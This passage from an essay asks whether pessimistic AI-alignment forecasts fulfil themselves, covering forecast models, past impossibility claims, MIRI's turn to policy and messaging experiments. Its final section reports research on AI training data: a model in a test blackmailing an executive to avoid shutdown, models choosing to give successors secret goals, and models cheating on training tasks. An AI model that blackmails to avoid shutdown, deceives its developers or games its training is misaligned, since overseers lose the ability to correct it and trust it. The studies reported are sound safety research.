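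Paying forecasters for accuracy could make matters worse. Oesterheld and colleagues show that when a forecaster knows how people will react, the report with the best expected score is usually not self-consistent. Suppose the forecaster in the alignment model is penalized by the squared difference between her forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 for success and 0 for failure. Her expected penalty is 0.21 if she announces 30% and only about 0.011 if she announces 1.1%, because failure is easy to predict when almost nobody is trying to prevent it. If she cared only about her score, she would therefore choose a very low forecast, even though it would discourage people from working on alignment. She would do slightly better still by announcing 0.1%, although the actual chance would then be 1%.

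### When the effect disappears

The model has two stable beliefs only because it assumes both that research makes a large difference and that researchers make one another more productive. In the table, those assumptions change but the rule for who joins stays the same.

| Assumption about research | Chance of success | Self-consistent beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Large effect, increasing returns | 0.01 + 0.29e² | 1.1%, 12.7% (unstable), 30% |
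| Large effect, constant returns | 0.01 + 0.29e | 30% |
| Small effect, increasing returns | 0.01 + 0.05e² | 1.0% |
| Small effect, constant returns | 0.01 + 0.05e | 1.3% |
| Alignment is impossible | 0 | 0% |

With a small effect and constant returns, a shared belief in a 30% chance would bring in every possible researcher, but the actual chance would be only 6%. If everyone believed the chance was zero, nobody would join, and it would still be 1%. Only a shared belief in a 1.3% chance would turn out to be correct. Belief still affects the odds, though, because the mistaken belief in 30% would raise them to 6%.

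When the effect is large and returns are constant, even a pessimistic belief attracts enough researchers to make success more likely than people believed. If everyone believes the chance of success is 1%, a twentieth of the possible researchers join, which raises the chance to about 2.5%. That attracts more people, and after several more rounds the belief reaches 30%.

According to Oesterheld and colleagues, there is exactly one self-consistent forecast if a one-point change in the forecast always changes the actual chance by less than one point. If the actual chance responds more strongly, there can be several self-consistent forecasts, but not always, as the second row of the table shows.

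Increasing returns may be the least realistic assumption in the model, because researchers tend to try the most promising ideas first and newcomers may add less. But even with constant returns, more than one belief can be self-consistent if people respond sharply to the odds. For example, if nobody joins when people believe the chance of success is below 10%, and everybody joins otherwise, then both 1% and 30% are self-consistent. A person choosing a career faces a threshold like this, since she either takes the job or doesn't. But different people have different thresholds, so the group as a whole responds more gradually.

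If alignment is impossible, the chance of success is zero whatever anyone believes, so pessimism doesn't cause the failure. Biggs's test for a self-fulfilling prophecy is whether a different belief would have led to a different outcome. Here it wouldn't, just as calm depositors couldn't rescue a bank that had already lost their money.

Most people are unsure whether alignment is solvable. The funder in the earlier example was 90% sure that it is, but put the overall chance of success at 9%. If pessimism drove away so many researchers that her estimate of the chance of a solution in time fell from 20% to 10%, the overall chance would fall to 4.5%. The 90% would not change, because pessimism doesn't affect whether a solution exists.

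Optimism also can't make an unsolvable problem solvable. Someone who thinks there is only a 5% chance that the problem is solvable has to reject the model's upper figure of 30%, however many researchers join.

### Warnings that prove themselves wrong

Gloomy forecasts might also attract researchers. In a footnote, Merton describes the "suicidal prophecy", which changes people's behaviour so that it fails to come true. Perdomo and colleagues mention crime forecasts, which can lead police to go to the predicted locations and deter the crime. People who warn publicly about AI presumably hope their warnings will have a similar effect.

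To model this, suppose that more people join when the outlook is worse, so that the share who join is e = 1 − c, where c is the shared belief about the chance of success, and that the actual chance is s = 0.01 + 0.29e. A shared belief of 1% then brings in nearly everyone and produces a chance of 29.7%, so the 1% forecast is badly wrong because people believed it. With a shared belief of 30%, some people become complacent and leave the problem to others, and the chance drops to 21.3%. Only a belief of about 23% matches the chance it produces.

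A warning that helps prevent the disaster it predicts can look like a false alarm. *Save 2050* (2026), a proposal for a worldwide forecasting platform, points out that people soon lose trust in a source whose predictions keep failing. Fewer people might therefore listen to researchers whose earlier warning worked.

Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, explains the difference between the two patterns by distinguishing two types of people. "Trackers" contribute to a common good if they expect others to contribute. "Hermits" contribute only if they expect too few others to do so. Expectations tend to fulfil themselves among trackers and defeat themselves in a group with many hermits. Somebody who joins alignment research because her friends are joining is a tracker, and somebody who joins because it is neglected is a hermit. The field probably attracts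 both, and the same forecast could discourage students and alarm a government into paying for more research.

Even if people react against forecasts, a correct public forecast exists as long as the outcome stays within fixed limits and changes smoothly with the forecast. Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Simon, proved this in 1954, according to Palacio-Vera. Economists have worried since the 1920s that such reactions might make it impossible to publish a correct forecast, according to *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026).

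The proof does not cover sudden reactions. Suppose a government starts a crash programme only when the published chance of success is below 10%. The actual chance is 40% with the programme and 5% without it. Every forecast below 10% is then too low, and every other forecast is too high. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found a related problem in models of whole economies, where a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

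Complacency could affect AI developers as well as researchers. A company that expects alignment to be easy may build powerful systems sooner, which leaves less time to solve the problem. Beliefs about AI progress could also shorten the time available. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) argues that if human-level AI becomes inevitable, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors believed it was. Neither version of the model includes the effect of beliefs on the time available. This effect could cancel the benefit of optimism if good news about alignment sped up developers more than it helped researchers.

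### What someone would have to measure

To find out which of these cases is closest to reality, someone would need to know:

- whether a worse forecast makes people more or less likely to join, and by how much;
- how much extra researchers raise the chance of success, and whether each one adds more or less than the last;
- whether the current shared belief is above or below any tipping point like the model's 12.7%;
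- how developers and governments respond to the same forecasts.

An experiment could measure the first of these by showing different forecasts to randomly chosen groups of students and counting how many later apply for alignment jobs. Counting people who have already left the field would be less reliable, because they may have had several reasons for leaving. Biggs describes similar experiments in schools, where researchers told teachers that certain pupils, chosen at random, had unusual potential. Under the most favourable conditions, 63% of those pupils later scored above the median of the others on an IQ test, compared with the 50% expected by chance. But statistical studies of ordinary classrooms suggest that teachers' expectations are usually accurate, so false ones have fewer chances to become self-fulfilling. Likewise, an experiment with alignment forecasts could show that a false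 forecast changes people's decisions, but not whether the forecasts people already believe are false.

The experiment would also have to test good news and bad news separately. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), 201 people repeatedly chose between taking one box and taking two, while an AI predicted their choice. When the AI always predicted two boxes, people adapted to the prediction and it became more accurate. When it always predicted one box, their behaviour stayed about the same.

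The effect of extra researchers on the chance of success is much harder to measure, because nobody can rerun the next few decades with a larger field. Even failure would be weak evidence that the pessimist had been right. Failure has a probability of about 99% if the chance of success is 1.1%, as the pessimist believes, and 70% if it is 30%, as the optimist believes, so it is only about 1.4 times as likely in the first case.

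Forecasters can still avoid part of the problem by saying what their estimates depend on. *Save 2050* recommends conditional probabilities for this reason, and Sarma and colleagues want forecasts to show how the odds would change under different investments and policies. In the original model, a forecaster could publish "1% if nobody joins, 8% if half the possible researchers join and 30% if they all do", and her forecast would be correct however people reacted to it.

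## Evidence on whether pessimism reduces research

Nobody seems to have run that experiment on students, so the evidence about how researchers react to pessimism is indirect. Some of it comes from other sciences, where respected people declared a goal impossible and their colleagues either gave up or carried on. Some comes from alignment itself, where one of the oldest organisations has stopped most of its technical research. Psychologists have also tested how the public responds to bleak messages, mostly about climate change.

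### When scientists declared a goal impossible

Quantum mechanics usually gives only the probability of each result of a measurement. Some physicists suspected that particles have further properties, called hidden variables, that would fix every result in advance. In *Mathematical Foundations of Quantum Mechanics* (1932), the mathematician John von Neumann published what many readers took to be a proof that no such theory could match the predictions of quantum mechanics.

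The proof depends on an assumption about adding quantities. In suitable units, an electron's spin along any direction always measures +1 or −1. Take two directions at right angles, x and y, and the diagonal halfway between them. In quantum mechanics, the *average* result along the diagonal equals the average along x plus the average along y, divided by √2. Von Neumann assumed that the individual results determined by hidden variables would obey the same rule. An electron with +1 along both x and y would then have to measure 2/√2, or about 1.41, along the diagonal, which is impossible because the result must be +1 or −1.

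Grete Hermann, a German mathematician and philosopher, objected in 1935 that this assumption begs the question, because individual results don't have to follow a rule about averages. Few physicists noticed. The physicist John Bell made essentially the same objection in *On the Problem of Hidden Variables in Quantum Mechanics* (1966). He used the example of measuring spin along the diagonal, which requires turning the magnet to a new angle and so is a different experiment from measuring along x and y and adding the results.

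By then David Bohm had published a working hidden-variable theory, in 1952. Bell later recalled that he had read about von Neumann's proof in a book by Max Born, then set the question aside and worked on more practical things until Bohm's papers appeared. This is direct testimony that the proof diverted one very able physicist. The evidence that it held back physics as a whole is weaker. Louis de Broglie had proposed a theory like Bohm's in 1927 and dropped it before von Neumann's book came out. Most physicists also ignored Bohm's theory after 1952, even though it was a counterexample to the proof, so they must have had other reasons for ignoring it.

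Artificial intelligence has a similar story about *Perceptrons* (1969), by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert. A perceptron is an early kind of neural network that, in its simplest form, multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and outputs 1 if the total is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. Minsky and Papert proved that such networks can't do certain simple tasks. The smallest example is to output 1 only when exactly one of two inputs is on. With both inputs off, the total is zero and the output must be 0, so the threshold can't be negative. Each input alone must push the total above the threshold. Both together then push it even higher, so the output is 1 when it should be 0.

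Minsky and Papert knew that a network with one more layer can do this task easily. They also wrote that they expected the extension to more layers to be "sterile", but they did not prove this. According to the usual account, the book stopped research on neural networks until the mid-1980s, when researchers popularised a good method for training several layers. Today's AI models build on that work.

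The sociologist Mikel Olazaran found this version too simple in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996). Some groups had already moved to other work in the 1960s because they couldn't train networks with several layers. A rival approach, which programmed computers to manipulate symbols, was attracting funding and researchers. Some researchers kept working on neural networks throughout the supposed gap. Olazaran still thinks the book mattered, because people read its proofs about simple networks as a verdict on the whole approach. But the book, the technical obstacle and the competition for funding all discouraged neural network research at about the same time, so the history can't show how much work the book prevented.

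Distributed computing, the study of how separate computers work together, offers a more encouraging example. Suppose several computers must agree on whether to carry out a bank transfer. Messages between them always arrive eventually but can take any length of time, and one computer might crash. Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson proved in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985) that no procedure without random choices can guarantee that the working computers ever reach agreement. The working computers cannot distinguish a crashed computer from a slow one. If they wait for it, they may wait forever, and if they go ahead without it, it may have acted on a different decision. The proof shows that some starting point leaves both decisions open, and that an unlucky series of delays can keep both open indefinitely.

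Researchers responded by changing the assumptions. Michael Ben-Or, who knew of the result before its journal publication, let the computers flip coins, so they reach agreement with probability 1 but not by a guaranteed deadline. In 1988, Lynch, who had helped prove the theorem, and her colleagues Cynthia Dwork and Larry Stockmeyer assumed that message delays eventually stay within some limit. Tushar Chandra and Sam Toueg later added "failure detectors", which try to identify crashed computers but can be wrong. The causal evidence is much better here than for von Neumann or *Perceptrons*, because these researchers discuss the impossibility result in their papers and explain which part of it they are avoiding.

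Giving up on a problem is sometimes correct. In 1775 the Paris Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine proposals for perpetual motion machines, partly because the search had ruined families who spent their money on it. Physicists had not yet formulated the laws of thermodynamics that rule out such machines, so the Academy relied on a long record of failure and on mechanical principles. There is little evidence that its decision stopped inventors, who have gone on submitting designs to patent offices ever since. Engineers who did give up lost nothing, and Sadi Carnot even used the impossibility in 1824 to derive a limit on the efficiency of heat engines.

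These cases suggest that an impossibility claim does the most damage when people apply it more widely than its proof allows. Physicists thought von Neumann had excluded all hidden variables, and readers of *Perceptrons* extended results about simple networks to complicated ones. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson's result was less discouraging because their paper stated its assumptions clearly enough for others to see which ones to drop.

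But four cases can't show how often pessimism does harm. Historians are more likely to write about an abandoned idea if it later succeeded, because few people want to read about ideas that were rightly abandoned. Most pessimists about alignment also make a different kind of claim, a forecast that success is unlikely in the time available, which nobody can refute by finding a flaw in a proof.

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute changes course

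The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is the best-known example of pessimists about alignment changing their work. Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, which they assumed would be moral because it was intelligent. He soon decided this assumption was wrong, and from about 2003 MIRI worked on alignment.

In 2017 MIRI began a new, engineering-heavy research programme. Nate Soares, who led the institute, wrote in December 2020 that the programme had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. For the next two years MIRI looked for better plans, ran some smaller research projects and debated with others in the field. Late in 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that he saw no way out through hard work alone.

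Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, announced in early 2024 that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. One reason he gave was that MIRI had less hope than before that anyone would find a technical solution in time. In a late 2023 poll answered by most of its researchers, the median estimate was that human-level AI would arrive in nine years. The other reason was that the public and politicians had been more willing to listen than MIRI had expected. An article in which Yudkowsky called for a worldwide moratorium on large training runs was the most-visited page on *TIME*'s website for a week. At a US Senate forum, Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, opened by asking the guests for their p(doom).

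Bourgon still thought policy was very unlikely to save humanity, but he considered every other plan even less likely to work. MIRI made the change because policy, which it had neglected, now looked more promising than alignment research, not because its overall estimate had just fallen. Bourgon wrote that the outlook was slightly less bleak than it had been a year earlier. Alignment researchers would also have more time if governments slowed AI down.

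In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI aimed to convince the major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced ("frontier") AI systems worldwide. It also asked governments and companies to prepare an "off-switch", the legal and technical arrangements they would need if they later decided to stop.

MIRI held to this course going into 2026. Soares and Yudkowsky had published a bestselling book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in 2025, and MIRI's governance researchers had drafted an international agreement to halt the race to superintelligence. Its median budget for 2026 was about $8 million:

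- $3.2 million for outreach;
- $2.6 million for operations;
- $2.3 million for research, much of it on governance, such as ways to monitor the chips used for AI.

MIRI said that it still supported "a small amount" of technical alignment research of its own.

MIRI abandoned most of its technical alignment research, but its total effort did not shrink for long. Its spending fell 30%, from $7.7 million in 2020, when its staff was largest, to $5.4 million in 2022, then recovered to about $7.1 million in 2025. Spending was lowest after the old research programme had failed and before MIRI had settled on a replacement. One organisation's accounts can't prove much, but they fit the idea that people cut back more because they lack a plan they believe in than because they think overall success is unlikely.

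One MIRI staff member added a dissent to the announcement of the decision, arguing that MIRI was better at research than at public persuasion and should aim its research at safety standards and other regulation. A reader outside MIRI predicted that it would have little political influence but would discourage other people from doing technical work, which would be the self-fulfilling effect described in the previous section. Nobody has counted the researchers who left the field or never entered it because of MIRI, or those who became interested in alignment through its publicity.

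In a 2022 essay urging readers to keep working for any improvement in the chance of survival, Yudkowsky wrote that he had "fought hardest" when that chance seemed to be around 50%. By 2022 he thought it was close to zero, and he was taking some time off and trying a little less hard. He reasoned that effort does the most good when the outcome is most uncertain.

He did work less when he thought the odds were lower. But he also said that the earlier push had partly burned him out and that he had known he couldn't keep it up forever, so fatigue could explain some of the change. He also didn't lose all his willingness to work in 2022, since three years later he was promoting a book and giving interviews about the danger.

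### The size and mood of the field

Alignment research grew as the warnings became louder, which is evidence against pessimism driving people out of the field on a large scale. Stephen McAleese, who has made the most detailed public counts, estimated in 2022 that about 300 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and about 100 on non-technical work such as policy. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, his estimates were about 600 and 500.

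The counts are rough, since AI companies don't publish lists of their safety staff and it isn't always clear who counts as safety staff. If they are about right, technical work doubled in three years while non-technical work grew fivefold, and the technical share of the field fell from 75% to about 55%. The field as a whole therefore shifted toward non-technical work, as MIRI did, but mostly by hiring new people rather than by closing research projects. Funding is harder to compare over time, because much of the money is now inside companies that don't report what they spend on alignment.

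The growth shows that pessimism didn't empty the field. It doesn't show that pessimism had no effect, because the same years brought ChatGPT, much more money and far greater public interest in AI. Without so many warnings, the field might have grown to 800 technical researchers, or only to 400. McAleese's later count, from September 2025, also can't reflect any effect of the estimates Hubinger and Shlegeris published a year afterward.

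There is less information about morale. In 2024, AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, surveyed more than a hundred alignment researchers. They generally disagreed that current research was on track to solve alignment before human-level AI arrives, but they were still working in the field. Hubinger has also stayed in his job at Anthropic despite his doubts. So doubting that the field will succeed does not by itself make people quit.

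A survey of people who work in alignment misses those who quit or never applied because they were pessimistic. Measuring pessimism's effect on morale would require surveying the same people every year, even after they change jobs, and asking separately about the field's chance of success and their own chance of making a difference.

### What bleak messages do to the public

Experiments can isolate the effect of a message, which case histories can't. In the largest relevant experiment, on climate change, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues tested 11 short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries (*Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, 2024). They randomly assigned each person to one intervention or to a control group that read a literary passage.

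One of the interventions was a "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change, written to produce negative emotions. Others made climate change feel more relevant to people's own lives, invited them to work together, or asked them to write a letter for a child to read in the future.

The researchers then measured four outcomes. Participants rated how strongly they believed in climate change and how much they supported policies to combat it, and said whether they would share on social media a fact about reducing emissions. They could also do a dull task, checking numbers for an even first digit and an odd second digit. For each page they completed, the researchers paid for a real tree, up to eight per person.

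| Outcome | Largest improvement over the control group | The gloomy message |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | 2.3%, from making it feel closer | Not the most effective |
| Support for climate policy | 2.6%, from the letter | Appeared to reduce support among people with low initial belief |
| Willingness to share information | 12.1%, from the gloomy message | The most effective of the 11 |
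| Trees planted | None | Fewer trees than the control group |

The gloomy message therefore made people more willing to do something easy but less willing to do something tedious, and it would have looked successful if judged by social media activity. Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest learned helplessness as one possible explanation, in which people come to feel that nothing they do, such as planting a tree, can make a difference to so large a problem. This mechanism would worry alignment researchers most.

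The study doesn't establish this, however. The invitation to work together, the letter, and the message that made climate change feel closer also reduced tree planting, and none of these told people that the situation was hopeless. All four interventions took longer to complete than the others, so people who had agreed to a survey of a certain length may have had less patience left for the number task. When the researchers adjusted for time, some interventions still had negative effects, but five others now had positive ones. About half of all participants also completed all eight pages of the task, so it couldn't measure any extra motivation they might have had.

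A later tournament of climate messages, *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (2025), had more encouraging results. However, one popular approach, giving people feedback on their own carbon footprints, failed to change behaviour.

Experiments on AI have mostly measured opinions. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes what people think of it, and found little effect. They also gave one group a "Doomsday" packet of extracts from three published articles about catastrophic risks and other serious harms from AI. The 97 people in that group whose answers they analysed came away with a more negative view of AI's effect on society and less confidence that testing can make AI safe.

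The second result is the closest these experiments come to pessimism about alignment, but it is less reliable than the first. Hou and colleagues asked different questions about safety testing before and after the reading, in the same order for everyone, so the later questions may have drawn gloomier answers regardless of the reading. By contrast, they asked the same question about AI's effect on society both times. They compared people in the Doomsday group only with their own earlier answers, not with a control group, and didn't measure whether anyone became more or less willing to act.

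*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard talk about Soares's book. Attendees estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. Among the 89 who answered both before and after the event, the median estimate rose from about 50% to about 70%. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%.

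People became more worried after the talk and gave the problem a higher priority, so the talk didn't make them resigned, at least not by the end of the evening. But they had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, the survey had no comparison group, and the speaker was one of the two people running it. Agreeing that something should be a priority also takes no effort, much like sharing a post.

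Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that messages about extinction have failed to produce lasting public engagement because people avoid thinking about death, find exponential growth hard to grasp and can't connect the danger to their own lives. To get people to act, they recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health instead, and say that a message test with 1,063 respondents supports this. Several of them work for advocacy groups with a professional interest in the answer. Their argument is about weak interest rather than despair, so even if they are right, the extinction messages may have failed to recruit people without driving anyone away.

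Another worry is that attention to extinction distracts people from harms that AI is already causing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 participants, who saw headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. People were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophic risks. The catastrophic headlines did not reduce that concern, which suggests that worrying about one danger doesn't make people worry less about another, at least in the short run.

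### From the public to specialists

A member of the public who plants three trees instead of four skips a few minutes of tedious work, while a researcher who leaves alignment gives up a salary, colleagues and years of training. The same discouraging message could therefore affect the researcher less, or its effect could build up over several years until she does something drastic. An experiment that lasts an afternoon can't show which of these happens.

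Specialists have also heard the arguments already. In Kestin and Soares' audience, 60% of the people who knew a little about the topic raised their estimates of the risk, and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. Ten people are too few to support a conclusion about experts, but across the whole audience, increases were smaller among people who knew more.

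AI experts who work outside safety may know the arguments about AI risk less well. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. This doesn't show that learning about safety makes people worried, because people who are already worried have more reason to learn about it.

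If established researchers barely react to one more warning, public pessimism probably affects the field mainly through people who haven't joined yet. Students and engineers in other fields resemble the newcomers in the Harvard audience more than the experts. The experiments on the public are therefore more useful than they first appear, but they don't show whether a newcomer who becomes more worried will apply for a job in alignment, join a protest or try not to think about it.

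The content of the message matters too. The climate message, the Doomsday packet and Soares's talk all described how terrible the consequences could be. A pessimist about alignment adds that the people working on the problem will probably fail. A severe danger gives someone a reason to act only if she believes her help would be useful. An experiment on alignment should therefore vary the severity of the risk and the usefulness of research separately, by telling everyone that the risk is high, but telling some people that research could reduce it substantially and others that research will hardly change it. The existing studies of AI messages don't do this.

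### Whether publishing bleak forecasts does more harm than good

Carissa Véliz told The Irish Times that forecasts of AI doom make the situation more dangerous because people pay so much attention to them and panic. She said frightened people "can get paralysed", or may hand power to those who don't deserve it in exchange for a promise of safety. She is particularly wary of technology companies that offer to manage a risk while increasing it.

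*Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes a related complaint from Nature's editors, who in 2023 called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive and wanted people to discuss present dangers instead. Their complaint is weaker than Véliz's argument, because Hoes and Gilardi's experiments suggest that people can keep both existential risks and present dangers in mind.

Abrams (2026), in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, argues that people who expect the apocalypse may feel that ordinary ethical rules no longer apply, as members of other extremist movements have. In April 2026 a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The suspect had earlier told interviewers that AI would probably end the human race. A few violent people are weak evidence of how audiences generally react, but even rare violence can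 do serious harm. Abrams still considers it "absolutely necessary" for the leaders of AI companies to be open about the risks, and objects only to language that relies on fear rather than facts.

People who publish bleak forecasts reply that hiding a high risk would be worse. MIRI says that many people at other organisations share its views in private but express milder ones in public. It thinks that audiences notice when someone is managing them, and that politicians will never pass strict enough laws unless they understand that their own children are in danger.

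The two sides are partly weighing different consequences, which a rough calculation can compare. The funder in the earlier example puts the chance of success at 9%. Suppose honest warnings discourage enough researchers to cut this to 8.5%, but also make governments more likely to impose a long delay, which would raise the chance of success to 30%. If the warnings make a delay five percentage points more likely, the overall chance becomes 0.95 × 8.5% + 0.05 × 30%, or about 9.6%, so the warnings help. They break even at about 2.3 points. These numbers are invented and leave out the abuses of power that Véliz fears, but they illustrate why evidence that warnings discourage researchers would not settle whether to speak out.

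A candid forecast can also be wrong. One critic who replied to MIRI's communications strategy praised its honesty but rejected its estimate of the risk. He thought MIRI's staff put the risk of doom this century above 80% without a global pause, while his own figure was below 20%. He also complained that MIRI makes few predictions that anyone could check before the disaster. If he is right, MIRI is discouraging some researchers and frightening the public with a mistaken forecast. But keeping the forecast private would make such a mistake harder to find, because outsiders couldn't criticise it.

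## Pessimistic writing in the training data of AI models

Pessimistic writing could also make alignment less likely to succeed, even if it persuades no one. AI companies train language models on text from the internet, and some of that text predicts that AI will turn on people. If models learn to behave the way the text describes, the people who wrote it will have helped cause what they feared.

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in an enormous collection of text. To predict how a story continues after an AI discovers that its owners plan to switch it off, the model has to learn what AIs in such stories tend to do. In post-training, developers turn the same model into an assistant by giving it example conversations and rewarding good answers, and they tell it that it is an AI.

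Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who posts online as TurnTrout, argued in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025) that a powerful model trained to predict blog posts about powerful models having bad goals may become more likely to adopt such goals. He thought the same posts might also help the model get around the security and monitoring meant to contain it. He wanted researchers to measure the effect in existing models and compare remedies on small ones. If those tests confirmed the problem, he wanted an AI company to try the remedies at full scale. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* quotes him as calling the effect still "pretty hypothetical".

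### Training models with and without the bleak text

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the first controlled test. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is far smaller than the leading models. Each model learned from 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text, a stage called midtraining. Only the text about AI differed:

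- One model got ordinary data.
- For another, the team removed every document that a list of keywords flagged as being about AI, 9.3% of the pretraining data, and filled the gap by repeating other documents.
- A third got ordinary data plus about 1% synthetic documents, written by other AI models, in which an AI faces a dilemma and does the wrong thing.
- A fourth got ordinary data plus about 1% synthetic documents in which the AI does the right thing.

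The researchers measured misalignment with 4,174 two-choice questions. In one, the model is designing its successor and must choose between giving it the developers' goals and secretly giving it the model's own. An AI model wrote the questions from texts about AI safety. It based 2,671 of them on blog posts, essays, podcasts and a fictional scenario called *AI 2027*, and the synthetic documents covered the same situations as these questions. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and had no matching documents.

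The table gives the share of questions on which each model chose the misaligned answer. It includes two extra models that got their synthetic documents only in a final billion tokens of training. The last column covers the matched questions after post-training, with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Training data | Matched questions | Textbook questions | Matched, after post-training |
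|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Misaligned examples throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Misaligned examples at the end | 74% | 68% | 43% |
| Aligned examples throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| Aligned examples at the end | 1% | 1% | 9% |

Random answers would score 50%, so before post-training, the model trained on ordinary data did barely better than chance. The 51% in the third row could also be little more than guessing, but the 74% and the fall to 9% could not. Training on documents about AI can clearly change how a small model answers questions like these.

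The second row matters most for real pessimists because only it tests text that people wrote. Removing that text lowered the misalignment rate by 14 points before post-training, but by only about 6 afterwards. The keyword filter also removed neutral and favourable text about AI, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from removing pessimistic text.

The third row shows that, surprisingly, the model that had seen misaligned examples throughout did better after post-training than the one with ordinary data. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to remove in post-training. But examples added at the end still did harm after post-training, so the timing seems to matter.

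Their post-training may also have done little to counteract what they learned in pretraining, since its safety examples mostly concerned misuse, such as requests for dangerous information. OLMo-2, an open model of about the same size released before the synthetic documents existed, chose the misaligned answer only 8% of the time under the same instruction, so a model can do well on this test without the favourable documents.

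An early summary of *Alignment Pretraining* reported that models moved back towards their earlier misalignment rates after harmless further training. The later version found no such change after further training on 728 million tokens of Python code and multiple-choice questions. The main results come from one training run per condition. They also rely on multiple-choice answers, because the models were too small to carry out long tasks on their own.

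### Larger models and harder tests

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, used the same synthetic documents on a model the size of o4-mini, a small reasoning model from 2025. One copy got 230,000 aligned documents, another got 230,000 misaligned ones, and a third got neither. OpenAI then trained all three on mathematics and coding problems, without safety training.

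The three models ranked in the expected order on Tice and colleagues' questions, though their scores were closer together. In more realistic conversations, the models trained on aligned and misaligned documents behaved similarly on all but two tests, and both did at least as well as the model trained on neither. When the models worked as agents, for example on impossible coding tasks that test whether a model will cheat, their average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests documents of either kind may make alignment a more prominent idea for the model, which later training can build on. It also says 340 million tokens may have been too few.

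In a test set in a fictional company, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 learned that an executive was about to shut it down and was having an affair, and it blackmailed him (The Next Web, *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI*, 2026). Anthropic mainly blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", according to *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"*.

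*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% by training on documents about the principles Claude is supposed to follow and stories about admirable AIs, even though neither resembled the test. This doesn't prove that stories about bad AIs caused the blackmail, because the new training could have overridden a habit that came from something else.

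Tice and colleagues also tried training on stories about good AIs, with poor results. They suspect that their models were too small to generalize from gentle stories to high-stakes dilemmas, which might explain why Anthropic did better.

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested how easily later training undoes such lessons. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages, and trained a 110-billion-parameter model on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter of fairness rules. They then gave it 8,192 practice examples in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest. When the charter later called for a more expensive crew, the model followed it 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favoured the cheapest crew cut this to 13%. In conversation, the model still endorsed the charter about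 as much as before.

This result weakens both the fear and the remedy. If a few examples can override what a model learned from 190 million tokens of text, post-training may easily correct bad expectations, but it may just as easily erase good ones. (The charter was new to the model, though, while the idea of a treacherous AI appears all over its ordinary training data and may be harder to shift.)

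Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found some evidence of such stubbornness. Models that learn to cheat on training tasks can become harmful in other ways too. To try to prevent this, Jose and Stastny first trained models on documents that presented such cheating as acceptable. The models described cheating more favourably, but still became broadly misaligned after learning to cheat. Presenting cheating as acceptable during the training in which they learned to cheat did prevent this. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents are good at adding new associations but much less reliable at replacing old ones.

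Frightening material can even have a good effect. *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment* (2026) trained image-processing models on pictures of weapons and dangerous situations, paired with questions that never mentioned safety. The models became harder to trick into giving harmful answers. This doesn't show that they had good goals, but it is another reason to doubt that models simply copy the mood of their training data.

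### Do real impossibility arguments resemble the test documents?

Each synthetic document describes what an AI did in a particular situation and why it preferred that to the alternative. Most impossibility arguments contain no such description. Alfonseca and colleagues prove that no checker can classify every program, and Agarwal's trilemma is about procedures for certifying AI systems. A model could learn both results without learning anything about what an AI assistant does when someone is about to switch it off.

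Other pessimistic writing comes closer. *Rewarded for not getting caught*, which Großmann co-wrote and cites, claims in its subtitle that alignment training "selects for conditional compliance". A model might learn from that phrase that systems like it behave well only when watched. MIRI comes closer still by predicting that a superintelligence built with current methods would act against people.

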